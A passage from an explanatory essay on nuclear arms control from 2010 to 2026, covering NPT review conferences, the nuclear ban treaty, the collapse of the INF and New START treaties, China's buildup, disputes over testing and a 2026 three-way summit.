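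The nuclear security summits avoided most of the problems that had stopped arms control. Each country could act alone, no government had to weaken itself against a rival, and Obama did not need the votes of 67 senators. They also dealt mainly with civilian nuclear material and left out military stocks, which make up most of the world's total. Even so, they missed Obama's target of securing all vulnerable material within four years, and the quarrel with Russia affected them too. Putin stayed away in 2016, after his foreign ministry complained that Washington was taking a privileged role in nuclear security.

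The other success was the agreement with Iran in July 2015. Iran gave up about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and almost all of its enriched uranium. It also accepted much closer inspections. In return it got relief from sanctions. American officials estimated that Iran would need about a year to make enough material for one bomb, compared with two or three months before the deal.

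Russia had supported the sanctions that helped bring Iran into negotiations. Samore told *Time* that this was part of a deliberate trade, in which the United States gave Russia strategic parity in New START "in exchange for cooperation on other key issues, Iran being the most important." His account gives some support to the claim in the 2007 *Wall Street Journal* article that disarmament would help diplomacy with Iran. But the article's reasoning was that American disarmament would make demands on other countries look fairer, whereas in Samore's account Russia helped because it got a treaty it wanted.

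### Obama's final count

Just before Obama visited Hiroshima in May 2016, the Pentagon published figures showing that the US stockpile held 4,571 warheads in September 2015, 702 fewer than at the end of the Bush administration. That 13 percent cut was the smallest by any post-Cold War administration, as Kristensen pointed out in *US Nuclear Stockpile Numbers Published Enroute To Hiroshima*. The United States also dismantled 109 retired warheads in 2015, apparently its lowest annual total since at least 1970. Officials blamed the low total on safety reviews, lightning and a strike at the plant. Kristensen estimated that Russia, despite its objections to a new treaty, had reduced its own stockpile by more than 1,000 warheads during Obama's presidency.

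About 44 percent of Obama's reduction in the nuclear stockpile came in his last sixteen months in office, without Russia's agreement or a Senate vote. In January 2017 Biden announced that the United States had cut 553 warheads since September 2015, leaving 4,018. That brought the total reduction under Obama to 1,255 warheads, or 24 percent, slightly more than Bill Clinton's 23 percent, according to Kristensen's *Obama Administration Announces Unilateral Nuclear Weapon Cuts*. Kristensen thought the 553 warheads had probably come from the reserve, so the cut probably took none off missiles.

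## 2010 to 2026: review conferences and the treaty banning nuclear weapons

While Washington and Moscow failed to agree on a second treaty, countries without nuclear weapons used the NPT's review conferences, where a single government can block agreement, to press all the nuclear powers to keep their promises. When this produced little, many of these countries wrote their own treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

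### How a review conference works

The NPT's 191 parties meet every five years, usually for about four weeks, to judge how well countries have carried out the treaty and to agree on what to do next. They try to adopt a final document by consensus, which means no party formally objects, so one government can block a text that the other 190 would accept. The treaty stays in force even if a conference ends without a final document.

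The president of the conference, a diplomat from one of the parties, writes and revises the drafts. According to *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026), an account of the latest conference, the president's main leverage on the last day is the ability to formally put a draft to the conference, which forces any government that still objects to say so in public. Few governments want to be seen as the only one blocking agreement, so they prefer to get a passage changed earlier, in private. A government can win many such changes without blocking anything, because everyone knows that it could.

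### The 2010 action plan

On 28 May 2010, seven weeks after Obama and Medvedev signed New START, the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty adopted a plan of 64 actions at their review conference. No review conference since then has agreed on a substantive document.

Twenty-two of the actions concern disarmament. In the *2010 NPT Review Conference 64-point Action Plan*, reprinted by Australia's foreign ministry, the nuclear powers renew their "unequivocal undertaking" of 2000 to eliminate their arsenals. They promise further cuts in all types of nuclear weapons, including stored ones. The plan also calls on them to reduce the role of nuclear weapons in their military doctrines and to report in 2014 on their progress. But it sets no warhead numbers or dates for cuts, and much of it only encourages states to act.

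Five years later, *The NPT Action Plan* (Gandenberger, Irsten and Acheson, 2015), from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, graded each action green, yellow or red. Only 5 of the 22 disarmament actions got green, meaning clear progress, while 6 got yellow and 11 got red. By comparison, 12 of the 24 actions on non-proliferation and 11 of the 18 on civilian nuclear energy got green.

The disarmament actions that went well required little of the nuclear powers. Gandenberger and colleagues found that governments were complying with four actions on the test ban, which required them to refrain from testing, promote the CTBT and help build its monitoring network. The researchers did not accept that the nuclear powers' policies were compatible with a world without nuclear weapons, because all five were modernising their arsenals or planning to.

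Reaching Critical Will was campaigning for a ban treaty and had a motive to grade harshly, but a research centre with no such campaign reached much the same conclusion. Its report, *Implementation of the Conclusions and Recommendations for Follow-on Actions* (Mukhatzhanova, 2015), called overall progress on disarmament "very limited". Britain had decided in October 2010 to reduce its arsenal to no more than 180 warheads, and the United States and Russia were carrying out New START. The five powers had also met regularly, but they spent a good part of their effort on a glossary of nuclear terms, which the plan had not called for. In 2014 they submitted reports on a common form, but most of the information was already public, and China gave no figures for its arsenal.

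But in a joint statement of February 2015, which Mukhatzhanova quotes, the nuclear powers said that the parties had adopted the plan "as a roadmap for long term action". The plan set no dates for cuts, so nobody could prove that the nuclear powers were late. They had been able to use the same defence under Article VI of the NPT for 45 years.

### From Oslo to a ban

The most influential sentence the parties adopted in 2010 expressed "deep concern at the catastrophic humanitarian consequences of any use of nuclear weapons". It was separate from the 64 actions they agreed. Ritchie (2022), in *A contestation of nuclear ontologies*, traces the ban treaty to this wording. Austria, Mexico, Norway, South Africa and Switzerland used it to shift the focus of disarmament diplomacy from the balance between the nuclear powers to what the weapons do to people. That gave every country a reason to be heard,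 because the effects of a nuclear war would reach beyond the countries fighting it.

Norway hosted the first conference on these effects in Oslo in March 2013, followed by Mexico in Nayarit in February 2014 and Austria in Vienna that December. UN agencies, academics, former military officials and campaigners presented evidence on what a nuclear explosion would do and the risk of an accidental one. Support grew quickly, from 16 governments signing a joint statement on humanitarian consequences in the spring of 2012 to 155 signing a similar one in 2014.

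The nuclear powers had called such initiatives a distraction, but the United States and Britain were among the 158 states that took part in the Vienna conference. At the end, Austria pledged to work to "fill the legal gap for the prohibition and elimination of nuclear weapons". Treaties already banned biological and chemical weapons, but no general treaty banned nuclear ones. By April 2015, more than 60 countries had endorsed the pledge.

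Supporters then moved the issue to the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote, so the nuclear powers could not block it. In October 2016 the Assembly voted to start negotiations. In July 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW), which entered into force in January 2021.

The TPNW forbids its parties to develop, test, produce, acquire, possess, stockpile, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. Unlike the NPT, it makes no exception for the five countries that had nuclear weapons before 1967. A nuclear-armed state can join if it agrees to destroy its weapons by a deadline, and a country that hosts another country's weapons can join if it has them removed. According to UNODA, the parties set the deadlines at their first meeting, in 2022.

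The ban treaty is much less specific about verification. Its text, as given in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), requires the parties to designate an international authority to "negotiate and verify" the irreversible elimination of weapons programmes. The treaty leaves to later negotiation the question of how inspectors would find a hidden bomb, which divided Schelling and Bollfrass in 2009.

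On 30 November 2026 the treaty had 75 parties, and another 26 countries had signed but not ratified it, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). Together they make up just over half of the UN's 193 members. After nine years, the treaty has well under 122 parties, the number of states that voted for the text.

### The argument for banning first

In the usual step-by-step approach to disarmament, the nuclear powers reduce their arsenals as relations improve, and a legal ban comes last. Supporters of the TPNW wanted to reverse this order because it lets the nuclear powers decide when conditions are right. They would ban the weapons first and use the ban to make possession shameful. Governments would then eliminate their weapons once they found that keeping them was too politically damaging. Ray Acheson of Reaching Critical Will argued in 2015 that such a stigma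 would create "normative and practical incentives" for faster cuts.

Ritchie gives a more theoretical version. He argues that nuclear-armed states depend both on their weapons and on a widespread belief that deterrence is common sense and disarmament a distant technical matter. In his view, poorer and weaker states can do little about the arsenals, but they can challenge the belief and create institutions based on a different one. Ritchie took part in UN research supporting the treaty, so he writes as a sympathiser.

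Critics have called the treaty "virtue signalling". It binds only countries that have no nuclear weapons, so none of the world's warheads is subject to it. Almost all of its parties had already promised under the NPT never to acquire nuclear weapons.

Supporters can answer that they never expected the nuclear powers to sign early, and that a treaty can change what people consider acceptable before it changes who has weapons. They can also say that waiting for the nuclear powers had already failed, which is a fair criticism of the step-by-step approach but doesn't show that a ban would do better.

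A stronger reply is that the ban could weaken extended deterrence without the consent of any nuclear power if certain American allies joined. Rauf (2026), in *The Bomb Wins Again*, estimates that the United States keeps about 100 nuclear bombs in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. If one of these countries joined the treaty, the bombs there would have to be removed, even if the United States objected. None of the five has joined so far.

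Stigma would also affect some governments more than others, because it depends on voters, journalists and members of parliament who can embarrass a government, and Britain and France have more of them than Russia, China or North Korea. A government that fears its rivals will ignore the stigma has a reason to resist it at home. French officials have described the TPNW as a destabilising treaty that endangers European security, according to Rauf, and have pressed other governments to keep away from it.

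The review conferences offer little support for the claim, also made by some opponents, that the ban damages the NPT. The 2015 conference failed before the ban existed, and disputes over other issues blocked agreement at the next two.

### Three failed conferences

The 2015 conference broke down over the Middle East. When the NPT's parties extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, Arab states agreed partly in return for a resolution calling for a regional zone free of nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. The zone would have required Israel, the only country in the region outside the NPT, to open its nuclear facilities to inspection. In 2010 the parties called for a conference on the zone by 2012, but the organisers never managed to hold it. Egypt walked out of a preparatory meeting in 2013 in protest, the first walkout in the treaty's history. In 2015 the United States blocked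 the final document over a new proposal for a conference on the zone, and Britain and Canada also objected.

In August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia alone blocked agreement at the review conference. It objected to references to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which its troops had occupied.

The 2026 conference opened in New York on 27 April, after American and Israeli attacks on Iranian nuclear facilities that were under international inspection. The United States insisted that the final document include the words "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that Iran refused, and complained that the president of the conference, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, had dropped an earlier passage condemning the attacks. On 22 May Viet announced that there was no consensus. He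 chose not to put the draft to the conference, so neither government had to block it in public.

The United States then proposed adopting only the part of the draft on improving future reviews. Japan supported this, but Russia and China opposed taking one part out of the package, so the parties did not adopt that part either.

It is hard to say whether the conference would have succeeded without the quarrel over Iran. Elbahtimy thought Viet had brought the parties "remarkably close" to agreement. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) suggests that another dispute might have stopped them anyway. To satisfy Russia, Viet had removed paragraphs on North Korea's weapons and on safety at Zaporizhzhia. This angered Japan, South Korea and several European countries, any of which could have objected at the end.

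Bad relations between the great powers only partly explain the failures. Chatham House notes that the 1985 review conference met when nuclear arsenals were near their Cold War peak and after Israel had bombed an inspected reactor in Iraq. The United States and the Soviet Union still worked together to get a document adopted, because both wanted to protect the treaty. In 2015, 2022 and 2026, at least one government cared more about a regional dispute than about adopting a document.

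None of the three decisive disputes was about disarmament, but the nuclear powers did resist making new disarmament promises. By the last day of the 2026 conference, they had already had most of the specific promises taken out of the draft.

### How five rivals weakened the 2026 draft

In public, the five recognised nuclear powers blamed each other. The United States criticised China's growing arsenal and accused it of a secret nuclear test. China said the United States was trying to shift its responsibility for disarmament onto others. Russia and China regretted that the United States had passed up chances to negotiate a successor to New START, which had expired in February. Yet Flatoff and Kimball report that the five "worked together to methodically eliminate" language that would have committed them to specific actions.

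The first draft was 13 pages long and the last was eight. The table compares some of the earlier wording with the final draft, using Elbahtimy's account, Kimball's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (2026), and the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Final draft |
|---|---|---|
| Talks among the nuclear powers | Begin disarmament negotiations, or at least pursue discussions urgently | "Constructive dialogue", which "could facilitate future arms control discussions" |
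| New START | A successor treaty | Removed |
| Modernisation and larger arsenals | Criticism of both | Removed |
| Permanent possession | Extending the NPT indefinitely does not mean keeping the weapons indefinitely | Removed |
| First use | A reference to no first use | Removed |
| Nuclear sharing with allies | An acknowledgement that the parties were discussing it | Removed |
| Reports by the nuclear powers | Interactive discussion in open session in every review cycle | A private session in the next cycle only |
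| Test ban | Support for the CTBT | Kept |

The final draft still referred to Article VI, verification, and the principle that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". It also stressed the need for the nuclear powers to ratify the CTBT and keep their moratoriums on testing. The United States had tried to remove the support for the CTBT, but a large majority of countries insisted on keeping it. This shows that the non-nuclear states could sometimes win when nearly all of them held firm and the nuclear powers were divided.

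It is unclear how closely the five coordinated. Rauf describes separate objections as well as a common effort. Russia, for example, wanted to replace "total elimination" of nuclear weapons with the more distant-sounding "ultimate and complete elimination", while France resisted even a neutral mention of the TPNW. Under a consensus rule they hardly needed a joint plan, because if each removed the commitments it disliked most, little would remain to bind any of them. They disagreed about who should disarm first, but each benefited when a duty that applied to all five was dropped.

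The American closing statement was blunter than the draft: "This is called the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, not the nuclear disarmament treaty." Rauf replies that Article VI is as much part of the NPT as the ban on acquiring weapons.

The non-nuclear states had made concessions on disarmament to get an agreement but got none. The New Agenda Coalition, whose pressure had helped produce the "unequivocal undertaking" in 2000, complained that the nuclear powers had shown less flexibility than everyone else. According to Elbahtimy, the draft had become so weak that many of the treaty's traditional supporters hardly cared whether it passed. The next review conference will be in 2031.

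The loss of a final document probably made little difference to disarmament, since the nuclear powers did so little with the one they accepted in 2010. The greater danger is to non-proliferation, the other half of the NPT's bargain. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the nuclear powers after the conference that they were wrong to assume other countries would keep their non-proliferation promises regardless. So far, no party has left the NPT over the three failures.

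### Has the ban changed any nuclear-armed state's policy?

There is no good evidence that the TPNW has influenced the nuclear-armed states. None of them has joined it or announced a cut because of it, and none of the five NPT powers has attended a meeting of its parties, even as an observer. All five are modernising their arsenals. American and British diplomats did attend the 2014 Vienna conference, but negotiations on a ban had not yet begun.

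The effect on allies has also been small. Of the governments under the American nuclear umbrella, Japan's would be a likely one to respond to stigma, because the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki have great moral authority there. Their organisation, Nihon Hidankyo, won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2024. But according to Arms Control Today, Japan did not observe the March 2025 meeting of the treaty's parties, despite strong pressure at home to do so.

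The ban has had some influence on what diplomats write. The final NPT draft of 2026, which was not adopted, mentioned the TPNW despite French resistance. IPS (2026), a news agency, also reported that the draft contained new references to the effects of nuclear testing on people and the environment, a subject the ban's supporters had promoted.

Supporters can reasonably say that it is too soon to judge. The treaty has been in force for less than six years, and Ritchie describes its purpose as a long struggle over ideas. Egeland (2025), in *The Struggle for Abolition*, a history of disarmament diplomacy since the 1960s, finds that new disarmament efforts have typically followed crises of legitimacy in the nuclear order. The ban fits that pattern, since it grew out of frustration with the NPT. That explains why so many countries wanted it, but not how it would lead a nuclear power to disarm.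 A clear sign of success would be a country that hosts American nuclear bombs sending them back, or a nuclear power citing the treaty as a reason for reducing its arsenal.

The parties held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. They adopted a declaration that attacks "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence", as quoted in Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). They also agreed to set up an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). Helping victims may be the treaty's most practical result for some time, because its parties can do it without the nuclear powers.

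## 2017 to 2026: the end of treaty limits and the return to larger arsenals

When 122 states voted for the ban treaty in July 2017, the United States and Russia still had two treaties limiting their nuclear forces. The INF Treaty, which banned land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, ended in August 2019. New START, which capped long-range weapons, ended in February 2026. China's arsenal grew from about 250 warheads in 2013 to more than 600.

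### How the INF Treaty ended

The United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles under the INF Treaty by June 1991. The right to inspect missile sites ended in 2001, and the United States and Russia then relied on satellites and other intelligence. In July 2014 the US State Department accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729.

Russia had apparently exploited a gap in the testing rules. A country could fly a missile further than 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher if it meant to deploy the missile on ships or aircraft. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, said Russia had done this with the 9M729, and had then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher at less than 500 kilometres. Each kind of test was legal by itself, but together, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range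 Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*, they gave Russia a mobile land-based missile with a banned range.

Russia first denied that the missile existed, then admitted that it did but denied that it could fly that far. Some NATO governments doubted the American evidence for years. In October 2018 the alliance's secretary general still said only that a violation was "the most plausible assessment", and the allies did not state outright that Russia had broken the treaty until December.

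Russia made accusations of its own, the most serious about the American missile defence base in Romania, whose launchers were of the same type that US warships use to fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. The United States said the launchers in Romania could not fire Tomahawks. But the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty* (2019) lists adapting them to do so among Washington's options once the treaty ended, so the Russian worry had some basis.

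American and Russian officials met in January 2019 to try to save the INF Treaty. According to press reports, Russia offered to display the 9M729 if the United States would demonstrate that its launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The Americans refused. Andrea Thompson, the under secretary of state for arms control, said that looking at a missile would not show how far it could fly, and that Russia had to destroy it. She was right about the inspection, but the United States also refused because it did not want missile defence to become part of the dispute.

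President Donald Trump cited Russia's violation when he announced in October 2018 that he would end the treaty, but he also complained that China was free to build the missiles the treaty banned. China had thousands of them. Russian officials had made the same complaint since the mid-2000s. In 2007 the United States and Russia jointly called on every other country to give up such missiles, but none of the countries that mattered did. Some analysts argued in response to Trump that the United States could counter China with weapons on ships and aircraft, which the treaty had never limited, and that it had few places in Asia to put land-based missiles.

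The announcement surprised America's allies. Angela Merkel, the German chancellor, and other European leaders won a 60-day delay for more talks with Russia, but the talks failed and the United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019.

Putin then said that Russia would not deploy intermediate-range missiles in any region unless the United States did so first. Since Russia still denied that the 9M729 had a banned range, it was unclear whether the promise covered the missile that had caused the dispute. In October 2020 Russia proposed a mutual moratorium that did cover it. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, told The Moscow Times (2025) that serious American engagement with this offer might have averted the war in Ukraine. That is hard to believe, because Putin justified the war on much broader grounds. Another expert, Andrey Baklitskiy, more modestly called the proposal "an invitation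 to a discussion".

Russia ended its moratorium on intermediate-range missiles in August 2025, citing American plans to station such missiles in Germany in 2026, according to Daily Sabah's *Russia ends nuclear missile moratorium, blaming US moves in Europe* (2025). By then it had fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine, and Putin was saying that production of the missile was increasing, according to Meduza's *Russia has abandoned its intermediate-range missile moratorium*.

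### New START's last five years

New START was due to expire in February 2021 unless extended. During 2020 the Trump administration tried to bring China into three-way talks and failed. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the administration then offered Russia a short extension in return for a freeze on warheads and new verification measures, which Russia rejected. Joe Biden became president on 20 January 2021, and two weeks later he and Putin agreed to extend the treaty for the full five years, after which it could not be extended again.

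By then inspections had stopped. The two governments had paused them in 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed them, so inspectors counted warheads on missiles for only about nine of the treaty's fifteen years.

On 28 February 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia formally suspended its participation in New START. It stopped sending data on its forces and missile tests, along with notifications of changes, and the United States then did the same. Putin said that Russia would return only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine and brought Britain and France into arms control talks. He later promised to keep to the treaty's numerical limits.

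Russia had been asking for the British and French arsenals to count since Obama's presidency, so the condition about Ukraine was a bigger change. During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow had mostly kept nuclear talks separate from their other quarrels, because they thought the danger of nuclear war was too great to let those quarrels get in the way. Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, rejected this in 2023 as "so-called compartmentalization", arguing that the United States picked out the issues it cared about and ignored Russia's. China has also tied nuclear talks to other disputes, suspending its talks with the United States in 2024 because of American trade restrictions and arms sales to Taiwan.

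The limits nevertheless seem to have roughly held without inspections. The State Department judged that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and may have gone slightly over it for part of the year. As Liang and Kimball note, it also had "high confidence" that Russia had not engaged in any large-scale activity above the limits. Satellites and other intelligence could rule out a big expansion but could not show whether Russia was a few warheads above or below 1,550. A few warheads make no difference to deterrence, but they mattered a lot in Congress because members who opposed the treaty were already arguing that Russia could not be trusted to keep one.

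Trump and Putin planned to discuss arms control at their summit in August 2025 but ended the meeting before reaching it. On 22 September Putin offered to observe the treaty's central limits for one year after it expired if the United States did the same. Trump told a reporter that this sounded "like a good idea", but his government never formally replied.

The American objection was mainly about China. On 4 February 2026, the day before New START expired, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said it was "impossible to do something that doesn't include China" (Sobhan 2026, *New START*). Some experts also saw little use in extending limits that inspectors could not verify. These are reasons to want a better treaty, but they don't explain why a year's restraint would have harmed the United States. It could not have added many missile warheads in that year, since loading them onto submarines would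 take many months and onto land-based missiles even longer. It could have used the year to negotiate with Russia and China.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Trump posted that American experts should work on "a new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead of extending the old one (quoted in Arms Control Association, *The End of New START and What's Next?*, 2026). A week later, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did. Both countries may stay near the old limits for now, but either can exceed them without breaking a promise to the other.

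The United States and Russia also lost the rules that came with the limits, including the promise not to interfere with each other's satellites and other means of monitoring. If a satellite fails now, analysts have one more reason to suspect an attack. Michael Elliott, who represented the US Joint Chiefs of Staff in the New START negotiations, described a slower effect in *Nukes Without Limits?* (2026), a set of interviews by the Council on Foreign Relations. He expects estimates of Russian forces to become less precise, and commanders who are less sure of what they face to "ask for more stuff".

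### How quickly the two largest arsenals could grow

Both countries could deploy more warheads without building new ones, because each has thousands in storage and missiles that carry fewer than they could. The table uses estimates from the Federation of American Scientists.

| Force | How it could grow | Extra warheads |
|---|---|---|
| US land-based missiles | Put three warheads instead of one on about half of the 400 missiles | About 400 |
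| US submarines | Load each missile with eight warheads instead of four or five | 800–900 in theory, 400–500 more realistically |
| US bombers | Load stored bombs and cruise missiles | Up to 800 |
| Russian land-based missiles | Restore warheads removed to meet the limits | About 400 |
| Russian submarines | The same | 200–300 |
| Russian bombers | Load stored weapons | Hundreds |

The lower estimate for American submarines reflects a drawback of loading every missile fully. A missile with eight warheads cannot deliver just one of them, so full loading would remove the option of a small strike.

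Bombers would be the fastest to arm, because crews could load hundreds of weapons within days or weeks. New START's counting rule for bombers had never prevented this. A 1992 decision to take bombers off alert kept the weapons in storage, so the treaty's end matters more for missiles.

American officials began preparing for larger forces before the treaty expired. In 2023 a bipartisan commission appointed by Congress recommended a range of options for expanding the arsenal. In June 2024 Pranay Vaddi, Biden's senior official for arms control, said the United States might need more deployed warheads in the coming years if its adversaries' arsenals kept growing. Biden's nuclear guidance that year did not order an increase. In July 2025 Congress provided $62 million to reopen the four launch tubes that New START had led the Navy to disable on each missile submarine, with work to begin after 1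 March 2026. The day after the treaty expired, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, said the United States was ready to expand its forces and field new shorter-range nuclear weapons "if directed by the President".

Replacing existing weapons has become far more expensive. CFR puts the current American programme at about $1 trillion over the next decade. The plan that Obama sent the Senate in 2010 came to $180 billion over ten years, less than a fifth as much, though inflation accounts for some of the difference and the totals may not cover the same items. Most of the new systems are late and over budget. For now this probably restrains the buildup, because putting more warheads on old missiles would take people and money from the programme to replace them. Elliott thinks the Pentagon is wary of anything that would compete with that programme.

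Russia has a stockpile of about 4,600 warheads, according to March 2026 testimony by the head of US Strategic Command. It has also developed weapons meant to get around missile defences. Putin presented several of them in March 2018, including Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, and Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile. New START was not written to limit either type of weapon. Russia has also said it has moved tactical nuclear weapons to Belarus.

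Smaller nuclear powers also changed direction. In 2010 Britain planned to cut its stockpile to 180 warheads, but in March 2021 it raised its ceiling to 260. France announced its own increase in March 2026.

### China's buildup and the American missile shield

China has expanded its arsenal fastest. Lewis (2026) writes in *The 700 Club* that it is on pace to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. It has about 550 launchers for intercontinental missiles, but only about 400 of them held a missile in 2025. The empty ones, mostly silos, make it hard to tell how large a force China wants. It could fill them all, or leave many empty so that an attacker who didn't know which silos held missiles would have to aim at every one.

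Chinese officials say little about their reasons for the buildup. The Arms Control Association thinks China wants to be sure it could still retaliate after an attack, and China did have reason to worry when it had 250 warheads and faced growing American missile defences and precise conventional weapons. But even if that is the reason, it is unclear when China will have enough. According to CFR, Chinese forces could match American ones by 2035, and a country that only wanted to be able to retaliate would not obviously need as many weapons as the United States.

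American planners see the new silos as targets. Austin Long, a former Pentagon official, told CFR that the United States must respond to "the growing number of targets in China" and should put a modest number of extra warheads on existing missiles. Jane Vaynman, a former State Department adviser, asked why Russia and China would not then add warheads too, which would put the United States "back with the same problem that you started with". The problem is harder with three countries than with two, because if the United States had a force large enough to threaten the weapons of both Russia and China at once, each would see a force far larger than its own.

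Missile defence adds to this. In January 2025 Trump ordered work on a shield for the whole United States, now called Golden Dome, which is to include interceptors in space. Earlier American governments said their homeland defences were meant to stop attacks from countries like Iran and North Korea, and that they relied on deterrence against Russia and China. Trump's order also covers attacks by major rivals.

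Russian officials had asked the Obama administration what would happen if a later president decided to go further on missile defence. About fourteen years later, a president did so with Golden Dome. Nobody knows whether it will work, but the decision shows that Russian officials had reason to distrust assurances that one president could give and another could withdraw. It doesn't prove that missile defence was their real reason for refusing further cuts in 2013.

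The Federation of American Scientists suggests that the United States could offer to give up the more ambitious parts of Golden Dome in return for Chinese limits. It describes a space-based shield as "fundamentally incompatible" with accepting that each side can destroy the other. That acceptance made limits on offensive weapons tolerable. Gorbachev demanded much the same trade from Reagan in 1986.

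### The dispute over nuclear testing

At the end of October 2025, Trump threatened to resume American nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. The United States has not conducted a nuclear explosion since 1992. Russia withdrew its ratification of the CTBT in 2023.

In February 2026 American officials accused China of setting off a nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020 and trying to hide it by "decoupling", which means exploding a device inside a large cavity to muffle the shock. They later put the explosion's size at ten tons of TNT.

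The organisation that runs the CTBT's monitoring network could not confirm this. Its head, Robert Floyd, said the network had detected two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart, more than 100 kilometres from China's old test site. The network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, which is about 50 times the size of a ten-ton explosion, and both events were far below that threshold. The data therefore neither support the accusation nor rule it out.

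Inspectors on the ground might have found out more, but the CTBT allows on-site inspections only once it is in force, which requires ratification by both the United States and China. American officials now say the treaty cannot be verified. On 8 October 2026 Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, argued against it at a UN event, which the American mission had advertised by calling the norm against testing "an illusion created by an unverifiable treaty". Yeaw was right that the monitoring network cannot detect the smallest explosions. The United States could help address that weakness by ratifying the treaty and, once it is in force, requesting an inspection.

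There were some signs of a more practical approach. On 1 May the United States, Britain and France proposed that the five NPT nuclear powers discuss ways of detecting tests of any size. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026), American officials told the *Wall Street Journal* in September that they had been talking quietly with China about the alleged test. CNN then reported that China had proposed that the two countries visit each other's nuclear weapons laboratories, but senior Chinese officials denied it within days.

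An exchange of visits would require little of either side and could settle more than the public accusations have. If the United States instead conducted a nuclear test explosion, other countries would have an excuse to do the same. China would probably gain the most, because it has carried out far fewer tests than the United States and has more to learn from new ones.

### The Shenzhen summit

Trump had wanted three-way talks on nuclear weapons since his first term. According to the White House, he raised them with President Xi Jinping on 24 September 2026, but China did not mention them in its account of the meeting. On 19 November he met Xi and Putin together for about 80 minutes in Shenzhen, China, in the first summit of the three countries' leaders.

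The presidents issued a short declaration with four numbered points, printed in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026). They promised to reform the United Nations, to increase supplies of refined petroleum, and to stop the International Criminal Court from abusing its jurisdiction. Nuclear weapons came last, in two sentences. The presidents repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. They gave no timetable and did not mention limits on anyone's arsenal.

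In January 2022, less than two months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the three largest nuclear powers had used the same sentence about nuclear war in a joint statement with Britain and France. As the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) points out, they had also stated their "ultimate goal of a world without nuclear weapons with undiminished security for all". The Shenzhen statement left that goal out. The 2022 statement had not led to any cuts, so the omission changed little in practice. But it showed how far official policy had moved since 2009, when even governments that had no plan to disarm thought it worth voting for abolition.

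Xi said in a statement separate from the declaration that nuclear weapons should be "completely prohibited and thoroughly destroyed over time". The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that he did not repeat China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it joins any talks. The omission could be a small opening for talks, but Trump's account of the Chinese position suggests otherwise. He told Fox News that morning that when he asked China to stop building, China asked whether he would cut 2,000 American weapons. "You only need about ten, if you really want to know the truth," he said, but added that cutting was hard for him to do.

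Putin admitted afterwards that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would have to comply with it, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported. Trump said he and Xi had also agreed that it was good to have guardrails for AI, but the declaration does not mention AI.

Ryabkov lowered expectations further the next day. He said the summit might become "a certain starting point", but he saw no grounds for saying that formal talks would begin soon, either with the United States alone or with China as well (Lenta.ru, *Рябков оценил возможность продолжения переговоров по ядерному разоружению*, 2026, in Russian). In June he had said that a full dialogue would require a change in American policy towards Russia (Rossiyskaya Gazeta, *Рябков*, 2026). By early December the three governments had not announced a date, level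 or agenda for the promised dialogue.

### Why equal numbers are so hard to agree on

New START gave both countries the same limits, which was fairly easy because their forces were already similar. Three countries with very different arsenals cannot do the same. The table applies some simple rules to rounded stockpiles of 3,700 warheads for the United States, 4,600 for Russia and 600 for China.

| Rule | United States | Russia | China |
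|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpile now | 3,700 | 4,600 | 600 |
| Equal cap of 1,000 | 1,000 (a cut of 73%) | 1,000 (a cut of 78%) | 1,000 (growth of 67%) |
| Equal cap of 600 | 600 (a cut of 84%) | 600 (a cut of 87%) | 600 (no change) |
| Everyone halves | 1,850 | 2,300 | 300 |
| Everyone freezes | 3,700 | 4,600 | 600 |

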